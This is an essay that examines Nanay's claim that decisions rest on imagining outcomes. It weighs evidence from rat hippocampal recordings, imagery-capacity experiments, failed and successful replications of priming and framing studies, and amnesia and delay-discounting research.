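In his article, Nanay writes as if every decision requires us to imagine the outcomes. He has since said that he didn't mean this, and he gives a counterexample. A large packet of Oreo biscuits contains 56 and costs 9.99. A small packet contains 27 and costs 4.99, so two small packets give you 54 for 9.98. The large packet is the better deal, because you get two more biscuits for one penny more. You work this out by arithmetic, then choose on the basis of what you believe and want. Imagining wouldn't help, since nobody can picture 56 biscuits clearly enough to tell them from 54.

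Other cases are less clear. Someone at a conference is sleepy and wants a coffee, but the café is five minutes away and the next talk starts in ten. A critic of Nanay suggested that she only needs to add up the minutes. Nanay replied that he would imagine standing in the queue, hurrying back without spilling the coffee and sneaking in late, and also nodding off during the talk, though he admitted that introspection isn't much of an argument. Both may be partly right, because she can work out by arithmetic that she would be late, but not whether being late is worse than falling asleep.

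Sometimes an agent doesn't need to predict an outcome because it is easy to try it and see. A Tetris player who wants to know whether a piece will fit can rotate it on the screen instead of in her head. Nanay is very sceptical of a study that concluded that expert players do this. The critic who raised the example replied that it is enough if some people could play that way.

Nanay also has to explain how animals choose. A cat that shuffles back and forth before a difficult jump presumably doesn't imagine its future self. He suggests that animals, and people in many of their choices, need only a pleasant mental image of one option or an unpleasant image of another. He calls this a rudimentary version of his model, but it leaves out the imagined future self and most of the detail about the outcome, so most of his explanation of why decisions go wrong no longer applies.

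People who choose by imagining may not know it. Nanay thinks they often explain such a choice afterwards by citing beliefs and desires that didn't produce it. If so, we can't find out how someone chose a job just by asking for her reasons.

### Imagining without noticing

People often make up their minds without being aware of imagining anything. Nanay can say that they imagine the outcomes unconsciously. He has argued that perception and mental imagery are so similar that, if perception can be unconscious, it is hard to see why imagery could not be. Amy Kind raised the problem of unconscious imagining in a commentary on his article. In a later paper, *Can imagination be unconscious?* (2021), she rejects four arguments for unconscious imagining, including the one from perception.

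Jennifer Church describes a mother who searches her child's room while she is alone in the house. The mother knows that nobody else is there, but she steps softly and keeps facing the door. Church thinks that she is unconsciously imagining someone in the house. Kind replies that the mother may just be being cautious, because she has been wrong before about whether the house was empty. People lower their voices on confidential calls for the same reason, even when they believe that nobody is in the corridor. Similarly, if Ana takes her umbrella without noticing any mental images, we can explain this by her belief that it might rain, without adding an imagined wet walk that she is unaware of.

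Kind also finds it puzzling how long an unconscious imagining lasts. Suppose Fred daydreams on Monday about winning the lottery, then goes on to imagine a political career. It is unclear whether he is still imagining the win once he stops thinking about it. He surely isn't on Tuesday, when he daydreams about losing the lottery and inheriting a fortune. This is less of a problem for Nanay, since a simulation that serves a decision can end when the stopping rule is met.

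Nanay's suggestion about pleasant and unpleasant images is also part of his answer to Kind, because an image might sway a choice without the person imagining anything as elaborate as being in a new job. If the person isn't aware of any images, this answer still requires unconscious ones. Nanay also readily accepted the philosopher L. A. Paul's proposal that people might model possible futures in ways that don't strictly count as imagining. This greatly weakens the objection to unconscious *imagining*, but it also weakens his contrast with the belief-desire account, since thinking through what one believes would happen is also a way to model the future.

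An experiment with Tetris might help test this. The game takes up so much mental imagery that clinicians have used it to block patients' unwanted images. If people use imagery to choose between jobs, whether or not they notice it, playing Tetris should disrupt that choice more than an equally distracting task without imagery. Tetris shouldn't have this extra effect on a choice between biscuits.

### Imaginings that are partly beliefs

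In another commentary, Neil Van Leeuwen wrote about imaginings that are "partially doxastic", or partly belief-like. When you imagine the job in the small town, what you imagine includes your beliefs that the town is small and the university is prestigious. If your picture of the town is part of a belief, like the image that guides someone around an armchair in the dark, then when you compare the two imagined jobs, you are partly comparing what you believe about them.

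Nanay agrees that beliefs shape and limit what you imagine, but he thinks you decide by comparing the imagined lives themselves, including the Saturday nights you made up. He rejects a version in which imagining a job only makes some of your beliefs more prominent, and you then decide by working out how far each job would satisfy your desires. That version would be a small change to the belief-desire account.

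He adds that beliefs support some imaginings much less than others. In his view, people deciding whether to have a child have no idea what they will be like as parents, so their beliefs don't support what they imagine at all. This overstates the case, because they know a good deal about broken nights and the cost of childcare, though not how much they will mind them.

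## Are the scenarios run side by side or one after another?

Nanay describes someone who imagines life in a small town, imagines life in a city, and takes the job she prefers. She needs both lives available to compare them, but she need not imagine them at the same time. If she imagines them one at a time, she has to keep some record of the small town while she imagines the city. That record may be only a verdict, such as that the evenings would be dull, and such a verdict looks a lot like a belief.

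### Three meanings of "parallel"

"Considering two options in parallel" can describe three different processes:

- *Simultaneous*: the brain works out both scenarios at the same moment.
- *Alternating*: it works on one for a fraction of a second, switches to the other, and then switches back.
- *Held for comparison*: it works out one scenario, stores the result, works out the other, and then compares them.

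A slow measurement can't distinguish running scenarios simultaneously from alternating between them. Suppose a researcher records one group of cells that represents a left path and another that represents a right path, and scores each group's activity from 0 to 1 in four short windows.

| | Left path | Right path | Average of each | Average of left × right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
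| Alternating | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each group averages 0.5 in both cases. Multiplying the two scores within each window separates the cases, because the product is above zero only when both groups are active together. Averaging over many trials can mislead in the same way. If an animal prepares to go left on half the trials and right on the other half, the average will show two half-strength plans, even though the animal never held both plans at once.

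Someone who imagines two scenarios in turn and then compares the results should retain some trace of the first result while working out the second. Disrupting her memory at that point should make her choose worse, even if she can easily imagine each scenario.

### Rats at a junction

The best-known evidence comes from rats in mazes. Each place cell fires when the rat is at particular locations, so researchers who record dozens of these cells can estimate, or "decode", the rat's position from the firing alone. Sometimes the decoded position differs from the rat's actual position.

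Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, found that when rats had to choose a path, the decoded position swept ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *On the use of cognitive maps* (2008), describes the experiments in detail. The recordings cover 237 cells in CA3, a part of the hippocampus, from three rats over four sessions. In two sessions, the rats ran through a maze with four T-junctions. After a wrong turn at the last one, they had to travel more than three metres before they could try again. In the other two sessions, the maze had a single junction, and a low or high tone signalled whether the food was on the left or the right.

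Sweeps occurred at the junction 0.63 times a second on average and lasted about 0.15 seconds each, so they took up about 9% of the rats' time there. Johnson compared the decoded probabilities for the two arms within each short window. When one was high, the other was usually low, so the sweeps did not go down both arms at once. Sweeps also occurred when a rat had turned into the wrong arm and didn't hear the click or tone it expected. The decoded position then ran forward to the feeder or back towards the junction.

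These rats probably made many good choices without sweeping both arms. If each sweep covers one arm, comparing the two would take at least two sweeps. There were only about 0.7 sweeps per lap, so on average at most about a third of laps could have included a sweep down both arms. The session with the fewest sweeps, 0.21 per lap, also had the highest share of correct choices, at 93% of laps. The researchers may have missed some sweeps, since they recorded only 33 to 72 cells per session, and four sessions are too few to show how sweeps relate to success.

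### Eight times a second

*Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports a faster pattern, which also occurred while rats were running. The researchers recorded 1,756 cells from 12 rats in a maze whose central arm split into a left and a right path. The rats had to alternate between the two paths, and no cue in the maze indicated which came next.

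As a rat approached the split, cells for the left path and cells for the right path could fire on alternate cycles of theta, a hippocampal rhythm of about eight cycles a second, so each path was represented for about 125 milliseconds at a time. This alternation appeared in pairs of cells as well as in decoded positions. The pairs are useful evidence because they show the alternation without a decoder, and a decoder that looks for a single position may favour one path even when cells for both are firing.

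The team counted a period as "constant cycling" if the decoded path switched over at least four successive cycles, or about half a second. They found 141 such periods, 93 of which were individually unlikely to be due to chance. They also shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times and found that the real data contained more cycling than expected by chance (*p* = 0.0034). So the alternation seems real, but "constant" describes only how regular it is within these periods. A related analysis used 1,683 passes through the maze, so most passes probably contained no such period.

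Individual cells were more likely to skip every other beat when the rat was approaching the split than when it was coming back, which suggests a connection with choosing. But the decoded *direction* also switched between the way the rat was heading and the opposite way, and a running rat is presumably not considering several times a second whether to turn round. The evidence for this second kind of switching is weaker for individual periods. Only 767 of 12,147 (about 6%) stood out, when chance would produce about 5%, although the pattern as a whole was more common than in shuffled data.

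A later paper by members of the same team, *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, suggests that such activity may represent alternatives in general, not mainly the animal's past or expected future. On this reading, alternation provides possibilities that a choice could use, but it doesn't show that the animal is choosing. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) reviews evidence that the prefrontal cortex also represents future paths, and that alternate theta cycles keep different paths separate. Their claim that a particular brain circuit is essential for this is still a prediction.

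We should be careful about applying this to Ana and her umbrella. Kay and colleagues note that humans and other primates don't appear to have a continuous theta rhythm, but also think a brain could alternate between possibilities without one.

### Competing movements

An animal escaping from a predator may not have time to imagine routes one after another. In his affordance competition hypothesis, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposes that the brain prepares several possible movements at once. These preparations compete, and information about the benefits and drawbacks of each movement influences which one wins.

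Cisek and John Kalaska reported supporting evidence in 2005 from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that helps prepare reaching movements. A monkey saw two possible targets in different colours, had to remember where they were, and then saw a colour that showed which one to reach for. Before that signal, cells that responded most strongly to one target and cells that responded most strongly to the other were both active. After it, activity rose in the cells for the correct target and fell in the cells for the other.

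These results may have the averaging problem described above. In *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (2018), Brian Dekleva, Konrad Kording and Lee Miller analyzed their recordings from the same area in a similar task. When averaged across trials, the recordings also made the monkeys seem to prepare both reaches. But on individual trials the monkeys generally prepared one, and switched if it turned out to be wrong. This is strong evidence against taking the averages at face value, at least in tasks like this one, though it doesn't rule out that some brain areas prepare two movements together.

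Preparing a movement is also different from simulating its outcome. The monkeys didn't need to work out which target was better, because the colour indicated it. Two prepared reaches could compete without the brain representing what would happen after either. Ana might imagine a wet walk and then a dry one while keeping reaches for both the umbrella and the door handle ready. So evidence that she prepares both reaches at once wouldn't show that she imagines both walks at once.

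### One ball at a time

The psychologists Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman studied imagined motion in people more directly in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), which reports nine preregistered experiments with 313 participants in total. Participants watched an animated ball bounce until it vanished, imagined the rest of its motion, and indicated when it would hit the ground. With one ball, their estimates matched the true times. With two, a model that moved one imagined ball at a time fitted their answers better than a model that moved both together.

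Timing can distinguish running scenarios side by side from running them one after another. For example, suppose that people imagine motion at its real speed and that two balls should land after 1 second and 1.5 seconds.

| How the person imagines the balls | First landing | Second landing |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| One to the end, then the other | 1 s | 2.5 s |
| Rapid switching, with equal time for each | 2 s | 2.5 s |

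If the person switches rapidly between the two imagined balls, each moves at half speed until the first lands after 2 seconds. By then the second has completed 1 of its 1.5 seconds, so it continues at full speed and lands at 2.5 seconds. We can tell from when the second ball lands whether the person imagines the balls together. If they don't, we can tell from when the first ball lands whether they are switching between the balls or imagining one after the other.

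Balaban and Ullman ruled out several other explanations, including that the limit came from having to give two responses. People did better when strong cues grouped the balls into a unit, but the limit didn't disappear. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) adds that people did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed, and that offering them money made no apparent difference. Ullman and Balaban had expected a limit of three or four, which is close to the roughly four visible objects that people can typically track, according to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*.

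People may be able to hold more than one imagined thing in mind even if they can move only one. In the magazine Undark, a researcher describes experiments that measured imagery by priming, the effect of imagining something on what a person sees next. Priming fell to chance when participants had to hold about three or four images. The images also became less vivid and less precise as the number grew. Together with the bouncing-ball task, this suggests that people could work out one scenario, keep a rough version of it, and then work out another. But the two tasks measure different things, and neither required people to compare options.

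A scenario also differs from a moving object. Ana's imagined walk includes rain, traffic and an umbrella, but she can judge that she would get wet without working out where each raindrop falls. Choosing a job depends even less on the exact timing of two movements. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that people simulate two detailed physical scenes at once, but weaker reason to doubt that they imagine two careers at once.

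### Leaving things out

If people can move only one imagined object at a time, they can't simulate every part of a busy scene. Ullman thinks the brain may run something like a video game, with shortcuts that keep the simulation manageable. In another interview, the Harvard Gazette's *Cognitive scientist explains how we 'see' what isn't real*, he describes what we imagine as "patchwork and fuzzy and not filled in". That remark is about mental images, though, and a person might leave the colour of a ball blank and still predict accurately where it will land.

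Ilona Bass, Ullman and colleagues tested the idea for physical predictions in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (2021). Other researchers had found that when people predict what will happen in a physical scene, they sometimes judge it more likely that two events will both happen than that a particular one of them will. Running a complete simulation many times would never produce this error, because every run that contained both events would also count towards each one. Bass and colleagues proposed that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. A question about two events can draw attention to an object that a question about one event leaves out. A model built on this idea closely fitted people's answers.

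This matters for choice because the wording of an option could affect which parts of it someone simulates. If Ana asks herself whether to carry the umbrella, she may imagine the rain but not the wind that would turn the umbrella inside out. If she asks whether to carry it through a storm, she thinks of the wind too. She might choose differently in the two cases, even though the weather is the same.

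### From a decoded path to a choice

To explain a rat's choice by scenario simulation, we need evidence that its brain represented a possible path, that something evaluated the result, and that the evaluation affected which way the rat went. The hippocampal recordings provide good evidence that rats' brains represent possible paths, but very little for the other two claims.

The rats could have solved these mazes without evaluating anything. In the alternation task, the rat needs to remember which side it visited last and go to the other. In the task with tones, it could learn to turn left after a low tone and right after a high one, much as Ana can rely on stored values without imagining her walk. Cells for both paths might be active simply because the maze contains both paths.

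Kay and colleagues found that the decoded activity didn't reliably predict which path a rat would take. They suggest that alternation could still help to drive decisions, since it is fast enough and is most common just before a choice. The rat may still be comparing the paths, because an animal that compares two paths fairly should represent both, whichever it goes on to choose. The difference between the choices should appear in how it evaluates the paths. Nor would activity that did predict the choice prove that the rat had compared anything. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that firing over the whole run predicted the choice well above chance, even in the stretch of maze before the paths divided, but a rat that had already decided to go left could also produce that result.

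Interventions provide better evidence, because researchers change the brain activity and then measure whether behaviour changes. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues used electrical pulses to interrupt short bursts of hippocampal activity, called sharp-wave ripples, in rats learning an alternation task. During these bursts, place cells often replay paths from earlier experience. The rats did worse on trips for which they had to remember where they had just been, although their place cells otherwise worked normally. So the bursts contribute to good choices. But they occur mainly when a rat is still or moving slowly, so they are not the rapid alternation that Kay's team saw in running rats. The pulses also interrupted the bursts regardless of which path the cells were replaying, and the interruptions may have harmed the rats' memory of the last trip rather than their evaluation of the next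 one.

A more informative experiment would interrupt only the activity that represents the left path and vary what the rat finds there. If rats use that activity to evaluate the path, interrupting it should make them go left less often when the food there is better and more often when it is worse, because they would lose the information that counts for or against going left. If the activity reflects a plan to go left that the rat has already formed, interrupting it should reduce left turns in both cases.

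## Do the two accounts predict different choices?

The recordings from rats don't show whether an animal compares the paths its brain represents. Choices might be better evidence if the belief-desire account and the simulation account predict different ones, but often the two accounts predict the same choice.

Suppose Ana imagines mornings without her umbrella, and it rains in them as often as it really does. As before, a dry morning is worth 0 to her and a wet one −5, so the average of a few imagined mornings may be well above or below the expected utility of −2. The typical gap is about 2.45 divided by the square root of the number of mornings, which is 1.4 for three mornings, 0.45 for thirty and 0.14 for three hundred. Carrying the umbrella is worth −1, which is 1 more than the expected utility of leaving it, so a gap of 0.14 will almost never change which option looks better. If Ana imagines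 three hundred mornings, she will almost always make the same choice as if she had multiplied probabilities and utilities, and an observer couldn't tell from her choice which method she had used.

When she imagines fewer mornings, she makes mistakes. She leaves the umbrella at home if fewer than one in five of them are wet, and tosses a coin if exactly one in five are.

| Mornings she imagines | How often she wrongly leaves the umbrella |
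|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 1% |
| 100 | about 0.001% |

The figure for three mornings is 0.6³, the chance that all three are dry. The rate falls quickly over larger increases in the number of mornings, but not at every step. It is 13% with four mornings and 23% with six, because one wet morning in four is enough to make her take the umbrella and one in six is not.

If Ana instead has fixed beliefs and desires and always acts on them, she takes the umbrella every day.

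### Adding noise to preferences

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same options twice. A belief-desire explanation can account for this by adding random noise to Ana's preferences. Perhaps the umbrella bothers her more on some mornings than on others. With the right amount of noise, she will leave it at home 22% of the time, so both accounts fit that error rate.

The two accounts also predict different choices when we vary what she risks. The table below shows how often she makes the worse choice. In every row, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −2 and carrying it has one of −1. The last column assumes that the effect of noise depends only on the difference between these two utilities.

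| If she leaves the umbrella | Three simulations | Thirty simulations | Fixed preferences with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing 5 | 22% | 1% | 22% |
| Certain loss of 2 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 2% chance of losing 100 | 94% | 55% | 22% |

When the loss is certain, every simulation gives the same result, so an unlucky sample can't mislead her, but three simulations will usually miss a rare, severe loss. A defender of fixed preferences could account for the case of certain loss by making the noise larger for options with more varied outcomes. But noise that is equally likely to push her either way can't make her choose the worse option more than half the time, so it can't explain error rates of 94% or 55%.

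People don't generally ignore rare disasters, though. They insure their houses against fires that would almost never occur in three imagined years. This counts against the version of the simulation account in which people run a few simulations with an accurate generator. A defender can reply that people imagine disasters on purpose, or that disasters come to mind easily. But the defender then has to say how often people imagine them, or the account will fit whatever people choose.

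The main remaining test is whether people make fewer errors when they simulate more. Researchers can't count someone's simulations, so they have to change the number indirectly, perhaps by giving her more time or fewer distractions. But these changes might also reduce noise, since someone who thinks for longer may remember more of what she believes and wants. The results would favour simulation more clearly if extra time reduced errors a lot for risky options and hardly at all for options with certain outcomes.

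### Warm cups, clean hands and a teddy bear

Nanay instead lists things that seem to change people's decisions without changing any relevant belief or desire, including the order of questions, a warm cup, a teddy bear, a comedy clip and clean hands. He argues that imagination is known to be sensitive to irrelevant surroundings. In one experiment, people tried to picture the New York skyline while unknowingly looking at a faint image of a red tomato, and they imagined New York at sunset. If people decide by imagining outcomes, irrelevant things should influence their decisions too.

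Several of the findings on his list have since held up poorly. The warm cup comes from a 2008 paper in which Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who had held hot coffee judged a stranger's personality to be warmer, and that people who had held a hot pad more often chose a reward for someone else over one for themselves. The two experiments had only 41 and 53 participants. *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth* (Chabris, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports repeating both with 128 and 177 participants, without letting the people running the sessions know who was in which group. The correlations were close to zero (−.03 and .02). *Replication of "Experiencing physical warmth promotes interpersonal warmth"* (Lynott, Corker and colleagues, 2014) had already reported repeating the reward experiment with 861 participants in total and finding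 no effect in any of three laboratories.

The replication record on hand washing is also poor, but harder to interpret. Nanay cites a 2006 paper by Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist for the claim that washing changes what people say they would be willing to do. FORRT's *Washing Away Your Sins*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists four failures and one success. Some of the failures concern another result in the same paper, the "Macbeth effect", in which people who have copied out an account of an unethical act find cleaning products more desirable. Earp and colleagues (2014) did not detect this effect in any of the experiments in *Out, Damned Spot*. The one success, in which cleaning reduced willingness to help, is closer to Nanay's claim, but it gives only weak support to a general claim about how people decide because the participants had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

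*Touching a Teddy Bear Mitigates the Negative Effects of Social Exclusion* (Tai, Zheng and Narayanan, 2011) measured participants' own generosity, although Nanay describes the study as showing that holding a bear changes decisions about other people's social behaviour. The researchers gave 181 students fake personality results, which told some of them that they would probably end up alone. Each student then evaluated a teddy bear, either on their lap or out of reach, and could volunteer for up to three further experiments. Among the students told they would probably end up alone, those who touched the bear volunteered for 1.10 experiments on average, and the others for 0.48. Touching the bear made no significant difference among the remaining students. In a second study, 95 students divided $10 with a stranger, and touching the bear again had an effect only among those who felt excluded.

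The study builds on earlier findings that exclusion makes people less helpful. Ng, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Three Unsuccessful Attempts to Replicate the Effects of Social Exclusion*, failed to reproduce such effects in studies of 249, 250 and 182 people. Their poster didn't test the bear, but it weakens the case that exclusion had reduced helpfulness, which is the effect the bear was supposed to undo.

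### Laughing before a moral dilemma

The evidence that the comedy clip changed people's answers is slightly stronger. In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) showed 79 people five minutes of either *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village. The participants then judged whether it would be appropriate to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. After the comedy, 10 of 41 approved, compared with 3 of 38 after the documentary. If one fewer person had approved after the comedy, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

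The closest later evidence comes from experiments with music. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes two studies in which students who heard happy music while making moral judgements were less sensitive to moral norms than students who heard neutral music. So mood may well affect such judgements, but the comedy clip experiment alone is weak evidence that it does.

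Valdesolo and DeSteno proposed that a good mood makes the idea of pushing the man feel less bad. That would fit Sripada's view that people evaluate an outcome by how they feel when they imagine it. But it would fit a belief-desire account equally well if a good mood temporarily weakens the desire not to harm anyone. The clip's effect is evidence only against a belief-desire account in which that desire is equally strong in every mood.

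### Two hundred saved, four hundred dead

Framing effects have held up much better. In the best-known example, from a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most prefer the certain option. But when the same options are described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most prefer the gamble.

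FORRT lists four replications of *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, all successful. Two used the disease problem, and one of these, part of a large multi-laboratory project in 2014, found a substantial effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Another replication, with 7,228 participants, used the paper's problem about going to another branch of a shop for a discount. When the discount was on a cheap item, 49% said they would go, compared with 32% when it was on an expensive one.

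A defender of fixed beliefs and desires might say that the two descriptions of the disease convey different information. "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) found that the usual effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the descriptions include only the good outcomes, only the bad ones or both. But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) found that an effect remains even when both versions include all the outcomes, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. That study had 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between complete descriptions.

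The same result is hard to explain with a simple simulation account. If people imagine only the outcomes the wording mentions, mentioning every outcome should remove the framing effect. A defender would have to say that the frame also changes how people feel about what they imagine, or which outcome they picture first. That is possible, but DeKay's results don't show that participants pictured anything. Of the theories the study compared, only one fitted the results, a revised account based on whether the stated outcomes are good or bad.

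Framing clearly counts against the version of the belief-desire account on which people care only about how many live and die and apply the expected-utility formula to those numbers, but it doesn't count against every version. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, which a description can shift. The same outcome can be seen as 200 lives saved if the reference point is 600 deaths, or as 400 lives lost if it is no deaths. Nanay himself says that prospect theory uses the belief-desire framework, if less explicitly than classical rational-choice theory does.

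### Pushing first, diverting second

Nanay gives two sources for order effects, and one of them has not replicated. In 2008, Stacey Swain and colleagues asked people whether a man knows the temperature if he can always estimate it correctly but is unaware that he can. The answers seemed to depend on which other case people had read first. FORRT's *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* lists one attempt to replicate this, which failed, and larger experiments since then have found no consistent effect. Deciding whether someone knows something is also not much like choosing between two actions.

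Order effects in moral dilemmas are more robust, and expertise doesn't seem to remove them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on trolley problems and a version of the disease problem. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and framing as other academics were, even when they said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue.

In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argue that the order in which cases are presented changes people's judgement of an action only if they would normally find it acceptable and have just considered one they find unacceptable. For instance, someone who has just refused to push the man off the footbridge may then refuse to divert a trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. Neither random noise nor a small sample of simulations would produce errors in only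 one direction. A belief-desire account can explain the pattern by a desire to answer similar questions consistently, and a simulation account by an image of pushing that lingers while the person imagines diverting the trolley. The order effect alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How much of Nanay's argument survives

Nanay's argument depended most on the findings that failed to replicate. It is hard to see how holding a warm cup could affect what someone believes about a stranger, so if the cup had changed people's judgements, something other than their beliefs would have had to explain it. Wording and order, by contrast, can easily affect what people attend to or how they compare the options.

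Nanay considers the reply that these influences work by making some beliefs and desires more prominent, but calls it "painfully ad hoc" because it needs both a feeling and a further state connecting that feeling to the decision. But there is plenty of independent evidence for moods. Valdesolo and DeSteno measured their participants' moods, and people who watched the comedy rated theirs at 4.57 out of 7, against 2.77 for the others. The imagination account also needs something to connect the influence to the decision. A red tomato can colour an imagined sky, but a soft toy doesn't obviously make an imagined stranger more or less likeable.

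So Nanay is right that fixed beliefs and desires with fixed weights can't explain all the choices people make, but his evidence doesn't show that people choose by comparing imagined outcomes.

### What comes easily to mind

Nanay's best remaining argument concerns availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people greatly overestimate deaths from homicide and fireworks, and underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes. Nanay thinks "coming to mind" can hardly mean anything except imagining.

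Suppose the chance of rain is 15%, low enough that Ana should leave her umbrella at home. If wet mornings come to mind twice as readily as dry ones, they will make up about 26% of the mornings she imagines, and she will carry it. As with any inaccurate generator, imagining more mornings won't correct the error.

A belief-desire theorist can say that the ease of imagining rain has changed her *belief* about the weather. Whether this is right depends on what she thinks the chance of rain is. If she thinks it is 26%, her choice fits her belief and desires, and the ease of imagining rain explains only why her belief is wrong. If she sincerely thinks it is 15% and still takes the umbrella, the theorist has more to explain.

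Most evidence about availability concerns how likely people judge events to be, so it counts against the assumption that people's beliefs are accurate. Few defenders of belief-desire explanation assume that. One of Nanay's examples comes closer to supporting his account. People who hold one ticket in a lottery of 100 want a higher payoff if they know that a single person, Jennifer, bought the other 99 than if 99 strangers bought one each. The odds are the same either way, as participants can easily see. Nanay suggests this is because Jennifer's win is easier to imagine than a win by one of the strangers.

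If that is the explanation, the result counts against any account on which people respond only to what they believe the odds are and the money they could win. But people might also dislike losing to Jennifer, or think it unfair that she has so many tickets, and those are ordinary desires. A test could give the other 99 tickets to a machine, which would remove any envy or unfairness but leave one easily imagined winner.

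### Choosing for a future one can't imagine

People with amnesia after damage to the hippocampus often can't imagine detailed events in their own future. If choosing requires such imagining, they should have trouble with choices about the future.

Researchers have tested this with delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A common formula is:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

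*V* is what the reward is worth to the person now, *A* is its amount, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose Ana can have 50 euros today or 80 euros in 30 days. If her *k* is 0.03 per day, the 80 euros are worth about 42 to her now, so she takes the 50. If her *k* is 0.01, they are worth about 62, so she waits.

Kwan and colleagues (2012) found that people with hippocampal amnesia made relatively normal choices about the future, although they couldn't imagine future events in detail. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* summarises this work and a later study, in which people with amnesia again discounted delayed rewards about as much as healthy people did. When the researchers then asked everyone to imagine spending the future reward, only the healthy participants became more patient.

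This is the strongest evidence against the version of the simulation account on which nobody can choose between futures without imagining being in them. The people with amnesia chose much as everyone else did. They presumably knew what money is for and that more of it is better, which may be all such a choice requires. A defender of simulation could group these choices with Nanay's biscuit example, in which people compare numbers and don't need to imagine anything. But then, unless something prompts people to imagine, the account would no longer cover choices between money now and money later, which are among the simplest choices about the future that psychologists study.

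Another possibility is that people with amnesia rely on stored values when they choose. Someone who became amnesic as an adult may have settled how patient to be with money long before the amnesia began. Researchers could test this by offering delayed rewards of a kind that the person has never had.

By contrast, damage to the hippocampus makes rats discount delayed rewards more steeply, according to *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain*. Perhaps people can fall back on general knowledge about what a later reward is worth, while rats have to rely more on a representation of getting it. If so, the simulation account might fit the rats' choices better than the people's.

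### Slower and less consistent

Hippocampal damage does affect some other choices. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review, reports that people with such damage do badly on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which participants learn from experience which decks of cards pay best. Most people come to prefer those decks, but these patients developed no preference. This may be only because they couldn't remember how each deck had paid. The review notes that few studies have formally tested how these patients make choices.

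A better test uses options that people already know well. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* describes an experiment in which participants said how much they valued familiar items and later chose between pairs of them. Patients with amnesia took almost twice as long as healthy people to choose, and their choices were less consistent with the values they had given. They made perceptual decisions as quickly as healthy people, so they weren't slow in general.

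This counts against an account on which people simply look up two fixed values and take the larger one, because the patients had been able to state those values but still had difficulty choosing. A simulation account can explain why they took longer and still made more errors, since their generators may have produced less useful evidence about each item. But a belief-desire account can explain this too, if choosing involves recalling what one believes about each item. Someone could remember that a snack is very salty, and count that against it, without imagining the taste.

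### Imagining the party

Healthy people become more patient when researchers ask them to imagine the future. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes the usual method. Participants list coming events, such as a wedding or a holiday, and then choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. The researchers label each later sum with an event expected at about the same time. In 20 of 24 experiments, participants who imagined the future discounted later rewards less than those in a control condition.

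Because participants might guess what the researchers hope to find, Rung and Epstein (2020), in *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, gave one group health information to think about and designed the task so that this group would also expect to change. Imagining the future still had a larger effect. Vivid thought is also not enough by itself. Many studies ask a control group to describe recent events, which takes similar effort and involves similar personal detail (*Putting prospection into practice*). O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, made this comparison with 160 people and found that those who imagined future events were more patient. When Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, asked people to recall past episodes, the results varied between experiments and even with how discounting was measured.

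Imagining the future can change a choice. This counts against a belief-desire account that treats the discount rate, *k*, as fixed for each person. It is less of a problem for an account in which imagining next month's holiday makes someone want money for it more, or reminds her that she will need some.

It also gives Nanay less support than it may seem to. In the usual experiment, the wedding will take place whichever sum the participant chooses, so she is not imagining the outcome of each option and comparing the two. Imagining the wedding may just make the future matter more to her. The experiment in which people imagined *spending* the reward is closer to scenario simulation, because they could spend it only if they waited. But the researchers told people to imagine this, so the experiment shows what imagining can do, not how often people do it unprompted.

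### Vivid imagery and none

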